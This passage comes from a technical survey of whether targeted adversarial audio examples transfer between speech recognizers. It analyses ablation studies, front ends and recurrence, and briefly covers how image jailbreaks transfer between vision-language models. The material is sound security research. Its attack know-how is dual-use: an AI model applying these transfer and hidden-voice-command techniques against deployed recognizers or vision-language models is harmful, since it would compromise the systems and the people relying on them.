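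Schaeffer and colleagues then tried near-copies of the source model. Another language model scored how harmful and helpful the replies were. The score was about 87.5% on the source model. On models with the same starting weights but extra training data, it rose from about 15% to between 40 and 60%. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. A picture made after one pass through the data scored only about 40% after three passes, against 30% with no attack. Two models with identical starting weights showed no transfer when one had gone through an additional training stage. Only pictures made on eight very similar models came close to the maximum score on a ninth, and these also failed on the model with the additional stage.

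In their later paper, Gupta and colleagues proposed an explanation. Two networks can compute the same function while arranging their internal representations differently. A change to the raw input then has the same effect on both, but a change to the internal representation does not. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, with $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect that carries over, as a fraction of the original effect, is about

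$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions this comes to about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts more like a change to a vision-language model's internal representation, because a connector feeds the picture into a language model built for text. As evidence, they found that text jailbreaks could transfer between these models, in some cases with 100% success, and that image jailbreaks transferred when the models' internal representations were closely aligned.

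This account does not extend easily to speech. By its reasoning, the perturbation should transfer, because a waveform is a recognizer's raw input just as pixels are a classifier's. But the proof assumes that both networks compute the same function on every input. Twin recognizers that agree on ordinary speech may still disagree on perturbed speech, and the DeepSpeech results suggest that they do.

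The negative result for vision-language models has not held in general. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report strong transfer from a single source model to models of other families. They attribute the earlier failures to overfitting to the source model and to the exact wording of the reply. This suggests that the failures came more from the attacks than from the models. But a jailbreak succeeds with any compliant answer, so the attacker doesn't need exact wording. An attacker who wants a speech recognizer to output a particular command has much less freedom to vary the wording.

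### How large is the gap?

The best evidence that targeted examples transfer less well between speech recognizers than between image classifiers comes from twin models. Targeted examples almost always transferred between twin image classifiers, despite their different seeds, but never between twin DeepSpeech models when the target text was unrelated, even with the same seed. Some of this gap is probably because the image classifiers had only ten classes, while DeepSpeech can output an open-ended set of sentences. The result is still striking because transfer should be easiest between twins.

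Even with easier targets, attacks transferred more often between image classifiers than between speech recognizers. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the label that the classifier ranked second for the unaltered image, the logit attack transferred 84% of the time, compared with 53% for the label ranked last. Between twin DeepSpeech models, the second-ranked transcript transferred in at most 40% of cases. However, the last of 1,000 labels is a much easier target than an arbitrary sentence, since there are about $10^{26}$ possible sequences of five English words by Olivier and colleagues' count. They tried to imitate this difference on CIFAR-10 by targeting several ranked labels.

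Comparing the 0% transfer rates between DeepSpeech models with today's image rates of 60 to 90% exaggerates the gap, because researchers designed those image attacks to transfer. The single-model image attack by Liu and colleagues is more comparable to the speech attacks, and it transferred only 1.6% of the time on average. However, their networks had different architectures, while the DeepSpeech models shared one, so transfer still appears harder in speech.

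Image attacks also tend to use larger perturbations relative to the signal. Zhao and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 130, changing every pixel by 16 gives an SNR of about 18 decibels. Olivier and colleagues ran their audio attacks at about 30 decibels, which means the perturbation had roughly a fifteenth as much energy relative to the signal. The image perturbations are not necessarily more noticeable, because eyes and ears differ, but their larger size gives the attack more room to change the model's output.

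Targeted attacks therefore do seem harder to transfer between speech recognizers than between image classifiers, but the gap is smaller than "0% against 100%" suggests. The early failures with vision-language models suggest that part of it comes from having to produce a whole sentence. None of these studies ran the same attack on an image model and a speech recognizer of similar size, with equally precise targets and perturbations equally large relative to the input, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to sound itself.

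## What happens when parts of a recognizer are removed one at a time?

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a system at a time and measures the effect. At ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference, Abdullah and colleagues presented an ablation study that looked for the parts of a speech recognizer that stop targeted examples from transferring. They named six factors: the type of input, the MFCC front end, the recurrent layer, output in the form of a sequence instead of a single label, vocabulary size, and the number of words in a recording. Researchers still cite the study for the view that targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real recognizers, as in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a paper on untargeted attacks.

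### Why the study needed a toy recognizer

Abdullah and colleagues could not tell which components of DeepSpeech affect transfer, because transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. If one component lowered transfer from one in a hundred thousand to one in a million and another had no effect, an experiment that counts exact matches among a few thousand recordings would show zero in both cases. The researchers attributed the 0% rate to the complexity of the model and its training data, and built a recognizer simple enough for some examples to transfer.

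They also wanted to keep known influences on transfer from hiding new ones. They collected eleven known influences from earlier papers and say their design controls for all of them.

| Factor already known to affect transfer | Handling in the toy experiment |
|---|---|
| Smoothness of the gradients | No dropout or other regularisation |
| Type of attack | One generic attack for every variant |
| Number of attack steps | A saved version every 50 steps, up to 500 |
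| Number of output labels | Nine words |
| Frequencies that the perturbation uses | No specific control described |
| Model architecture | The same for source and receiving models |
| Model accuracy | 92 to 95% wherever reported |
| Model complexity | About 250,000 parameters |
| Agreement between the models | Identical training, with agreement measured afterwards |
| Confidence of the adversarial example | Above 0.99 on the source model |
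| Asymmetry between source and receiving model | Average over both directions |

Most of the evidence for these factors comes from image classifiers, and much of it concerns untargeted attacks. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer an analysis that covers several of them. If the attacker takes a small step of length $\epsilon$ along the source model's gradient, the receiving model's loss changes by about

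$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\lVert g_r\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $g_r$ is the receiving model's own gradient with respect to the input and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attack therefore transfers better when the receiving model is sensitive to its input and when the two gradients point in similar directions. The source model's complexity matters for a different reason. Complex models tend to have a bumpier loss, so the attack can settle in a dip that exists only in that model.

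Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern on handwritten digits. Examples made on a network with no hidden layers fooled deeper networks 63 to 64% of the time, while those made on one with eight hidden layers fooled the other networks only 29 to 31% of the time. They also found that transfer can be far easier in one direction than the other. With a five-step attack on photographs, examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 network 59% of the time, but examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 16% of the time. Similarity between decision boundaries therefore cannot fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions.

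Model agreement here means how close the models' decision boundaries are to each other. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this for handwritten digits in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Along an adversarial direction, the average distance from an image to one network's boundary was 1.64, and the average distance between that boundary and a second network's was 0.32. On those averages, a perturbation about 20% larger than the minimum needed to cross the first boundary would cross both.

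An attack can overfit the source model if it runs for too many steps. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports that a basic iterative attack on images became less successful on other models as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

### A recognizer for nine digits

Abdullah and colleagues used only the numbers one to nine from Speech Commands, a public collection of single spoken words in clips of one second or less. Volunteers recorded the clips on phones and laptops, wherever they happened to be (Warden, 2018, *Speech Commands*).

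Abdullah and colleagues' control recognizer follows the same steps as DeepSpeech on a much smaller scale, with a convolutional layer, a recurrent layer and a fully connected layer between the MFCCs and the character labels. The recurrent layer uses the simplest kind of cell instead of an LSTM. They trained five copies with the same data, settings and random seed, which averaged 95% accuracy.

Abdullah and colleagues ran the attack without a cap on loudness, keeping only the energy penalty. They attacked only recordings that all five models transcribed correctly, and tried to turn each digit into each of the other eight. Each attack ran for 500 steps, and they saved a version every 50 steps if the source model's confidence in the target exceeded 0.99. This gave 4,050 examples. They tested each one on the other four models and averaged the results over all the pairs.

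There were fewer than 4,050 separate attacks, since one attack could contribute up to ten saved versions. If every version qualified, there were only 405. With that many independent attacks, the standard error of a rate near 42% is about 2.5 percentage points, so sampling noise in the recordings is unlikely to explain the large differences between variants. Variation between models is harder to judge because each variant has just five models and the paper gives averages without the spread between pairs.

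### The results

For each variant, Abdullah and colleagues changed one thing, trained five new models and repeated the attack.

| Variant | Accuracy | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: nine spoken digits | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Images of digits in place of audio | 93% | 92% | 19% |
| Trainable layers in place of MFCCs | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent layer | 94% | 91% | 88% |
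| One label for the whole recording | Not reported | Not reported | 99% |
| 30 words in place of nine | 92% | 87% | 19% |
| Four digits in a row | 95% | 86% | 4% |

The transfer rate varied widely for models this similar. Replacing the recurrent layer more than doubled it, and requiring one label per recording made transfer almost certain. Requiring four digits instead of one nearly eliminated transfer.

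The single-label variant is the most informative because it kept both the MFCCs and the recurrent layer. Neither can block transfer by itself, at least in a recognizer this small. They reduced transfer only when the network also had to label every frame. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that having to label a sequence gives the receiving model more chances to make a mistake. If it mislabels a few frames at the start of "cat", it may output "hat", and the attack fails.

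Changing the front end added 18 percentage points, removing recurrence added 46 and simplifying the output added 57. These gains cannot all be independent, because together they would raise the 42% control to 163%. Changing one part at a time cannot show how the effects combine. To find out, Abdullah and colleagues would have had to train recognizers with several of the changes at once, for example one with neither MFCCs nor recurrence.

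The low rates should also be compared with chance. The 19% for images is only slightly better than the 11% expected from guessing among nine digits. The same 19% is a much stronger result with 30 words, where guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

### What else each change altered

Each change affected more than the factor it is named after. Replacing the recurrent layer with a convolutional one came closest to isolating a single factor, since the new layer had roughly as many parameters and accuracy and agreement each fell by just one point. But a recurrent layer carries information across the whole recording, while a single convolutional layer works within a fixed window. The jump from 42% to 88% could come from removing recurrence itself or from giving the network less context.

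Removing the MFCCs made the network larger, since the new layers had to learn their filters. Larger models usually transfer less well, so the rise in transfer to 60% may understate the effect of the front end. But agreement between the models also rose, from 92% to 94%, which would favour transfer.

The variant without MFCCs was the only one in which the number of attack steps made a clear difference. Its transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, while the control's rate stayed flat. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the longer attacks overfitted the source model, and that MFCCs normally prevent this by removing fine detail from the features, which smooths the decision boundaries. They argue that smoother boundaries also make a model harder to fool with a transferred example.

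That explanation combines two opposing effects. According to the analysis by Demontis and colleagues, adversarial examples transfer better when the source model is smoother and worse when the receiving model has smaller gradients. In this experiment, the source and receiving models always had the same front end, so the results cannot separate the two effects. Making examples on models with MFCCs and testing them on models without, and then the reverse, would have separated them.

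For the image variant, Abdullah and colleagues took 128-by-128-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, joined the rows end to end, and fed the resulting 16,384 numbers to the recognizer as audio. Vertically adjacent pixels ended up 128 samples apart, so a vertical stroke became a pulse that repeats 125 times a second at 16,000 samples per second. The front end then computed MFCCs from this signal, and Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that the periodic structure may have affected the features. They still conclude that images are harder to transfer than audio, but the result applies only to images in a pipeline built for speech. Their MNIST examples always transferred between ordinary image networks.

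Moving from nine to 30 words reduced agreement from 92% to 87%. Abdullah and colleagues argue that this five-point drop is too small to explain a fall of more than 20 points in transfer. That is plausible but unproven, because models that mostly agree on clean speech can disagree much more on perturbed speech. The larger vocabulary also added training data, with nearly three times as many recordings by Warden's counts for the current version of the dataset. Warden also chose some of the added words to be confusing, including "tree" because it sounds like one of the main words, presumably "three".

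For the four-digit variant, Abdullah and colleagues joined four recordings into one, such as "one nine one nine". This made the audio four times as long and raised the number of possible answers from nine to 6,561. All four digits had to match. If each digit transferred independently at the control's rate, the whole sequence would transfer about 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. Agreement fell to 86%, the lowest of all the variants.

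The 86% agreement figure is hard to interpret because the paper never defines agreement. If each model is right 95% of the time, an average pair can disagree on at most 10% of recordings, since at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, so agreement between pairs could not be as low as 86%. The figure may be the share of recordings on which all five models agree, or accuracy may be calculated per digit and agreement per sequence. Without a definition, it is hard to say how much of the fall in transfer comes from the models having become less alike.

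The most serious gap in the controls is loudness. The attack did not limit the size of its perturbations, and Abdullah and colleagues report no signal-to-noise ratios, so the perturbations may have differed in size between variants. If replacing the recurrent layer made the source model harder to fool, the attack would have produced louder perturbations, which might have transferred better for that reason alone. Boundary measurements by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a modest increase in size can be enough to improve transfer, at least for untargeted attacks on digits. The experiment also can't show whether 42% of examples would still transfer under the usual loudness limits for attacks on full-size recognizers.

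### From nine digits to real speech

In *Wav2Letter*, Collobert, Puhrsch and Synnaeve (2016) had already built a full-size recognizer without a recurrent layer, using only convolutional layers. Their best model has 23 million parameters, about 90 times as many as the toy. In the version that takes the raw waveform, each letter score depends on about two seconds of audio. They also replaced CTC with their own training loss, which has no blank symbol and marks doubled letters with a special label.

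Abdullah and colleagues trained several models of this type on LibriSpeech with identical settings and attacked them in the same way as the toy. No example transferred. Replacing the recurrent layer in the toy had raised transfer to 88%, but here a recognizer with no recurrence was as resistant as DeepSpeech. They don't say how many examples they tried, so we can't put an upper limit on the true transfer rate.

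They had expected this result. In their view, the model's size and the complexity of its output are enough to keep transfer at zero, so removing one obstacle makes no visible difference while the others remain. The toy model's results show that this is possible. Removing its recurrent layer raised the transfer rate from 42% to 88%, which multiplied the odds of transfer by about ten. Suppose that removing recurrence also multiplies the odds by ten in a large recognizer where one example in 100,000 transfers. The rate would rise to about one in 10,000, and a test with a few thousand examples would probably still find none.

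But the wav2letter result is equally consistent with a less favourable reading, that recurrence might matter only in very small networks and something else might decide the outcome in large ones. If transfer is zero both before and after a change, we can't tell whether the changed factor is irrelevant or its effect is hidden. The same is true of the unsuccessful ablations on DeepSpeech.

A more gradual measure would help, such as the probability that the receiving model gives to the target text, which may rise even when the transcript does not change. Olivier and colleagues later tracked this for one adversarial example by plotting the receiving models' loss on the target text at each step of the attack. With such a measure, researchers could run the ablation on a full-size recognizer. They could also gradually enlarge the toy recognizer to see where transfer disappears and which factors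 still matter at each size.

The claim that complexity forces transfer to zero also lacks a direct test. Abdullah and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the number of words but never varied the number of parameters alone. For the effect of size, they relied on the earlier work on classifiers, where adversarial examples from larger models transferred less well but still transferred. The weak-attack explanation in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* also remains possible, since the perturbations may have been overfitted to the DeepSpeech source model.

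Experiments on newer architectures confirm that removing MFCCs and recurrence is not enough to make targeted examples transfer. Olivier and colleagues trained two sizes of wav2vec 2.0, which has neither, on LibriSpeech without self-supervised pretraining. Examples made on one had character-level scores of only 19 to 23% on the other, about what an unrelated sentence would score.

### The forecast

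Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognizers would probably stay resistant to the targeted transfer of existing gradient-based attacks. They argued that the features that hinder transfer also make recognizers more accurate, so developers would keep them. Transfer would be even harder with real speech than in their toy task, because real speech has a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words and sentences that average around 15 words. They advised researchers to work on other attacks, particularly those that exploit the signal processing in the recognizer's front end.

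The argument is strong for the output. A general-purpose recognizer has to handle many words and produce transcripts of varying length, so its developers cannot switch to one label per recording. Speaker recognition offers some support from outside the toy experiment. Systems that identify a speaker whatever the words have a similar pipeline but do not produce a transcript, and Abdullah and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted attacks transferred between them. They suggested adding a speech recognizer to check the spoken text, so that an attack would have to fool both systems.

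The ablation's own results suggest that a recognizer doesn't need MFCCs or recurrence to be accurate. Accuracy was 95% without MFCCs and 94% without the recurrent layer, compared with 95% for the control. The evidence from larger systems is mixed. wav2letter had a word error rate of 7.2% with MFCCs and 10.1% with the raw waveform, though Collobert and colleagues expected the difference to disappear with enough training data. wav2vec 2.0, which came out before the ablation, used neither MFCCs nor recurrence.

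Results reported later in 2022 challenged the forecast. Olivier and colleagues, including the ablation's first author, found targeted success rates of up to 81% between large recognizers with self-supervised pretraining. These models have up to a billion parameters and transcribe whole sentences, so neither size nor a sequence output always keeps transfer near zero. Olivier and colleagues note that the models should be somewhat easier to attack than DeepSpeech because they lack MFCCs and recurrence, but by the ablation's reasoning that should have been far from enough to produce such high rates.

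## Does the feature-extraction front end prevent transfer?

Image classifiers almost always work directly on pixels, while many speech recognizers work on features that a hand-designed front end computes from the sound. In *SoK*, Abdullah and colleagues list this difference among the main reasons findings about images may not apply to speech. Two explanations for poor transfer involve the front end, and both depend on what it keeps and discards.

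### What MFCCs keep and discard

The front end usually starts by fading out the edges of each frame, which holds about 20 milliseconds of sound, or 320 samples. A Fourier transform then expresses the frame as a sum of waves at evenly spaced frequencies:

$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} s_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

Here $s_n$ is the $n$-th of the frame's $N$ samples. The size of the complex number $F_k$ gives the strength of wave $k$, and its angle gives the phase, the point in the cycle where the wave starts. MFCCs use only the size.

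A frame of four samples shows how large a change can leave the features unaffected. The frames (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) contain the same wave, a quarter of a cycle apart, and in both the sizes of $F_0$ to $F_3$ are 0, 2, 0 and 2. The difference between the frames is (−1, 1, 1, −1), which has twice the energy of either one. Adding it to the first frame changes every sample but leaves the features the same. Real frames overlap, so a change must preserve the features of several frames at once, which greatly limits such changes.

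Next, a set of mel filters adds up the energy in overlapping frequency bands. The bands are evenly spaced on the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch:

$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

with $f$ in hertz. A band near 7,000 Hz is about 4.5 times as wide as one near 1,000 Hz, so the features describe high frequencies only coarsely. The logarithm of each band's energy comes next. It discards nothing, but it makes doubling the energy of a quiet band count as much as doubling that of a loud one. A faint perturbation can therefore change the features a lot where the speech is quiet.

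Finally, a cosine transform turns the $N$ logarithms, now written $s_n$, into coefficients:

$$C_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} s_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}$$

$C_0$ measures the overall level and $C_1$ the tilt from low to high frequencies, while later coefficients describe increasingly fine ripples. The front end keeps the first few coefficients and drops the rest. For example, four bands with values 4, 2, 3 and 1 have coefficients 10, 2.4, 0 and 2.1. Rebuilding the bands from only the first two coefficients gives 3.6, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.4, which keeps the downward slope but removes the zigzag.

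The table follows one frame through a front end with 40 mel bands and 13 coefficients.

| Step | Numbers per frame | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 320 | – |
| Fourier transform, sizes only | 161 | Phase |
| Mel filters | 40 | The exact position of energy within a band |
| Logarithm | 40 | Nothing |
| Cosine transform | 40 | Nothing |
| Truncation | 13 | Rapid changes from one band to the next |

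Log-mel features, which Whisper uses, stop after the logarithm, so they keep the zigzag but still lack phase and fine detail within each band. The convolutional front end of wav2vec 2.0 receives the audio samples, which contain phase, and learns which patterns to respond to. Its output may be closer to MFCCs than this suggests. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) argues that a recognizer's convolutional layers learn to mimic and surpass the MFCC filters, although this is an interpretation of how strongly an attack disturbed each layer.

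### Mismatch and smoothing

One explanation for poor transfer is that the two recognizers have different front ends. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the source model's features by about $J_s\delta$ and the receiving model's by about $J_r\delta$, where each $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the audio samples. The attacker chooses $\delta$ for the effect of $J_s\delta$, without taking $J_r\delta$ into account. If the front ends differ, the change in the receiving model's features may be too small or in a direction that doesn't bring the output closer to the target transcription.

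Abdullah and colleagues propose a separate explanation, that MFCCs give each network smoother decision boundaries, which are harder for transferred examples to cross. This could apply even when both models have the same front end.

If mismatched front ends hinder transfer, adversarial examples should transfer poorly from waveform models to MFCC models, because a perturbation made on a waveform model can rely on phase, which an MFCC model discards. Transfer in the other direction should be easier, because any perturbation that changes the MFCCs also changes the waveform.

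### Tests across representations

The most direct tests of mismatch come from systems that choose among a few labels, where transfer should be easier than for whole sentences.

In *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) studied systems that decide whether a recording comes from the claimed speaker. They trained one recurrent network on mel spectra and another on MFCCs, using the same dataset. They perturbed the mel features with a single gradient step, rebuilt audio from them and gave it to the MFCC model. Its accuracy fell from 81% on rebuilt clean audio to 62.25%, and the share of impostors it accepted rose from 16% to 46%. When the mel model received its own perturbed features directly, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 37.5%. The MFCC model's drop in accuracy was therefore roughly two-fifths as large, even though rebuilding the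 audio may have weakened the attack. However, MFCCs are only one transform away from mel spectra, so the mismatch between the two front ends was mild.

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) ran a more demanding test, from spectrograms to waveforms, in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They trained two networks to sort music into ten genres, one using spectrograms and the other using waveforms. They perturbed the first network's spectrograms, rebuilt the audio with the original phase and fed it to the second network, whose accuracy fell from 77.99% to 27.91%.

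That is a large effect, but the test made transfer easy to achieve. Any wrong genre counted as a success, and the perturbation was loud, at an average SNR of 14.6 decibels. Koerich and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same loudness, so some of the drop may come from ordinary sensitivity to noise. The waveform network's first layer was also a frozen bank of Gammatone filters, which split sound into frequency bands much as the ear does. This makes that layer closer to a mel front end than wav2vec 2.0's learned layers are.

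*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes the most informative comparison. It tests attacks that try to make detectors classify synthetic speech as genuine. Three of the detectors used the same network design, ResNet, with different features: MFCCs, an ordinary spectrogram, or LFCCs, which are like MFCCs but with evenly spaced frequency bands. A fourth used a different design, RawNet, which takes the raw waveform. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

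| Source model | LFCC model | MFCC model | Spectrogram model | Waveform model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| MFCC | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Spectrogram | 96% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Waveform | 64% | 39% | 99% | 100% |

Differences among the three hand-designed front ends hardly affected transfer. Changing their settings, such as the number of coefficients, also had little effect, with transfer rates between them staying at 74% or higher. Perturbations made on the waveform model also worked on the others, especially the spectrogram model, which also discards phase. Perturbations transferred poorly only to the waveform model, which is the opposite of what front-end mismatch predicts.

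Deng and colleagues also trained waveform models that took inputs of different lengths, and attacks transferred between them only 0 to 1% of the time. Attacks between ResNet models with matching features transferred 95 to 100% of the time across the same changes of length. The waveform models resisted attacks even from models with the same kind of input, so the 0% column doesn't by itself show that waveforms and spectra are incompatible in one direction. Something in the waveform models' architecture or learned filters may be responsible. The study never trained a ResNet on waveforms or a RawNet on spectra, so its results can't rule this out.

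*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) shows the same asymmetry at much lower rates. It compared four log-mel classifiers with one waveform classifier on 41 types of sound. Untargeted examples made on log-mel models fooled the waveform model at most 0.2% of the time, while examples made on the waveform model fooled log-mel models 0.6 to 3% of the time. Between log-mel models the rate was still only 0.2 to 10%, so a shared representation did not guarantee transfer. The attacks aimed for very faint perturbations, and those made on the waveform model were louder than the rest, which may account for the asymmetry. The smallest rates also rest on very few recordings, since with 246 sounds and two attacks, 0.2% is a single example.

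### A disagreement over deepfake detectors

Two studies of deepfake detectors draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, tested two small detectors that use LFCCs, LCNN and SpecRNet, and a large one that takes waveforms, RawNet3. Without an attack, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often, was about 2%. Attacks made on one small detector and transferred to the other raised it to an average of 20% on LCNN and 32% on SpecRNet. Transferred attacks raised it to only 6 to 11% when RawNet3 was either the source or the target.

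Kawa and colleagues first suspected that attacks transferred between the two small detectors because both used an LFCC front end. Attacks with an MFCC front end gave comparable results, so the researchers attributed the transfer to the networks' similar size instead. RawNet3, the third detector, has 15.5 million parameters, over 30 times as many as either of the small ones. The researchers do not say whether both small detectors switched to MFCCs. If both did, they still shared a front end, so the result cannot rule out the shared front end as the explanation.

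*D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) used the same two small detectors along with RawNet2 and RawNet3, and concluded that differences in feature extraction hinder transfer. The comparison has the same weakness, because the detectors that take waveforms also have a different architecture. Speech recognizers differ from each other even more. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most untargeted perturbations made on Whisper-small transferred poorly to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 recognizers. These recognizers differ from Whisper in their front end, encoder and output method, and any of these differences could explain the failure. Any of them could also explain why targeted perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 fail on Whisper.

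### Evidence for smoothing

The main evidence for smoothing is that transfer rose from 42% to 60% when Abdullah and colleagues replaced the MFCCs in their spoken-digit recognizers.

In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) measured transfer between classifiers of everyday sounds such as sirens and barking dogs. They trained three image-style networks, ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, on each of three sound representations. Averaged over all network pairs and three datasets, the transfer ratio was 0.58 for MFCCs, 0.62 for ordinary spectrograms and 0.69 for wavelets, another way of splitting sound by time and frequency. Mismatched inputs cannot explain this ranking, because the source and receiving networks always used the same representation.

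The differences are modest, though, and the order varied between pairs. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also perturbed the representations themselves, and equal-sized changes to MFCCs and to a spectrogram may not be equally strong. The researchers suggest that spectrograms transfer better because they contain more information. This is compatible with the smoothing explanation but does not establish it.

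In the experiments by Kreuk and colleagues, the MFCC models were easier to fool directly than the mel-spectrum models, although smoother boundaries might be expected to make them harder to fool. On one dataset, accuracy under a direct attack fell to 25.75% with MFCCs and 37.5% with mel spectra. On another, it fell to 10.2% with MFCCs and 24.4% with mel spectra. Here too the perturbations acted on features with different scales, so the gap may partly reflect the units, but these results don't support the idea that MFCCs make models robust in general.

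Discarding detail should also help transfer in one respect, because an attack has far fewer ways to exploit the source model's peculiarities through 13 coefficients per frame than through 320 samples. If smoothing is why the digit recognizers with MFCCs still had the lower transfer rate, its effect must outweigh this benefit.

### What shared front ends do and do not carry across

The DeepSpeech twins show that transfer can fail without a front-end mismatch. MFCCs have no trained weights, so every twin computed the same features from a given recording, and $J_s$ and $J_r$ were identical. The receiving network got the same features that had produced the target text on the source network, but it output something else, so the failure must have arisen in the layers after the front end.

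Attacks on the signal-processing stage do transfer between recognizers. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) exploited how different recordings can produce nearly the same features. They turned speech into audio that people hear as noise but speech systems process as the original speech. The attacks worked on all 12 speech and speaker recognition models they tested, including seven proprietary ones, without knowledge of the models' weights.

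This is strong evidence that recognizers discard similar information, but these attacks perform a different task from targeted transfer. They start with a command that the recognizer already transcribes correctly and change how it sounds to people. The features stay close to those of normal speech, which well-trained recognizers transcribe alike. A targeted adversarial example sounds almost unchanged to a listener but pushes the features into unusual combinations, which even twins transcribe differently. As of their 2022 ablation study, Abdullah and colleagues knew of no signal-processing attack that both sounded clean and produced a chosen sentence.

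Signal-processing attacks can also be untargeted. In *Kenansville*, Abdullah and colleagues estimated that such attacks would transfer between five recognizers with a probability of 3 to 87%, depending on the pair. They counted how many recordings had at least as much distortion as the receiving model needed on average to fail, rather than replaying each recording to the other recognizers. This method assumes that the amount of distortion matters and its exact form does not, which is plausible for an attack that only has to damage the transcript, but not for one that has to produce a specific sentence.

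The front end is therefore probably a contributing cause of poor targeted transfer, but not the main one. In the digit recognizers, replacing the MFCCs closed a little under a third of the gap between the control's transfer rate and 100%. Among full-size recognizers, targeted transfer was still poor for the wav2vec 2.0 models without self-supervised pretraining, which don't use MFCCs.

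## Do recurrence, temporal context or the type of decoder prevent transfer?

Since the two DeepSpeech models had identical front ends, the difference in their outputs must arise in later layers. Abdullah and colleagues suspected the recurrent layer, largely because it was the only type of layer in their recognizer that image classifiers lacked. Researchers working on other recurrent systems had also failed to show targeted transfer. Abdullah and colleagues proposed no detailed mechanism, but the mathematics of a recurrent layer suggests one.

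### How a small difference can grow along a recording

A recurrent layer keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at every frame. The simplest version is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ holds the features of frame $t$, and $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned weights. A perturbation that changes the state at frame $s$ by a small amount $\Delta h_s$ also changes it at later frames, by about

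$$\Delta h_t \approx J_t\, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{s+1}\, \Delta h_s, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}$$

Each $J_k$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. All of them contain the same weights $U$. If two twins have slightly different $U$, they multiply slightly different matrices, and the gap between the products can widen at every frame.

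Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, so a change to it can be drawn as an arrow on a page. The source model turns the arrow by 10 degrees per frame, and its twin turns it by 11. The attacker chooses a change that, after 90 frames in the source model (1.8 seconds at DeepSpeech's 50 frames per second), points in the direction that favours the next letter of the target text. In the twin, the arrow has by then turned 90 degrees too far, so its effect on that letter is $\cos 90° = 0$. After only 10 frames, the change would still have 98% of its intended effect in the twin.

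This is so damaging because the recurrent network uses the same weights repeatedly. In a deep image classifier, every layer has its own weights, so the differences between twins partly cancel. If each of 90 layers were off by one degree in a random direction, the typical total error would be $\sqrt{90}$, or about 9.5 degrees, and the change would keep almost 99% of its effect.

This argument only works if the layer retains changes for many frames. If the arrow also shrank by 5% per frame, only 1% of it would remain after 90 frames, and most of the perturbation's effect would come from nearby frames, where the twins still nearly agree. LSTMs, which Mozilla's DeepSpeech uses, are designed to preserve information for longer than the simple layer above. Abdullah and colleagues expected LSTMs to reduce transfer further, but their reason was the additional weights, and they did not test this.

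Ordinary speech passes through the same chain of multiplications, yet the twin models transcribe it alike because training pushes both towards the correct transcript. Training doesn't push them towards the same output for the unusual states that a perturbation creates.

Almost every example transferred between the spoken-digit recognizers with a single output label despite their recurrent layer, which is some evidence against the mechanism. But their clips lasted at most a second, which left little time for the twins' hidden states to diverge. A better test would track the hidden states of two full-size twins on the same adversarial recording. If the mechanism is correct, the beginning of the target text should transfer more often than the end in a recognizer that reads the audio in only one direction.

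### Half a recording does not give half the target text

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, found that the source model itself often needs the whole recording to produce the target text. They made adversarial recordings with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, cut each one in half, and transcribed the first half on its own. The recordings averaged about four seconds. Their examples include the following:

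| Recording | Transcript of the whole | Transcript of the first half alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps |
| Short target | hey google | he is |
| Medium target | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate |
| Long target | hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer |

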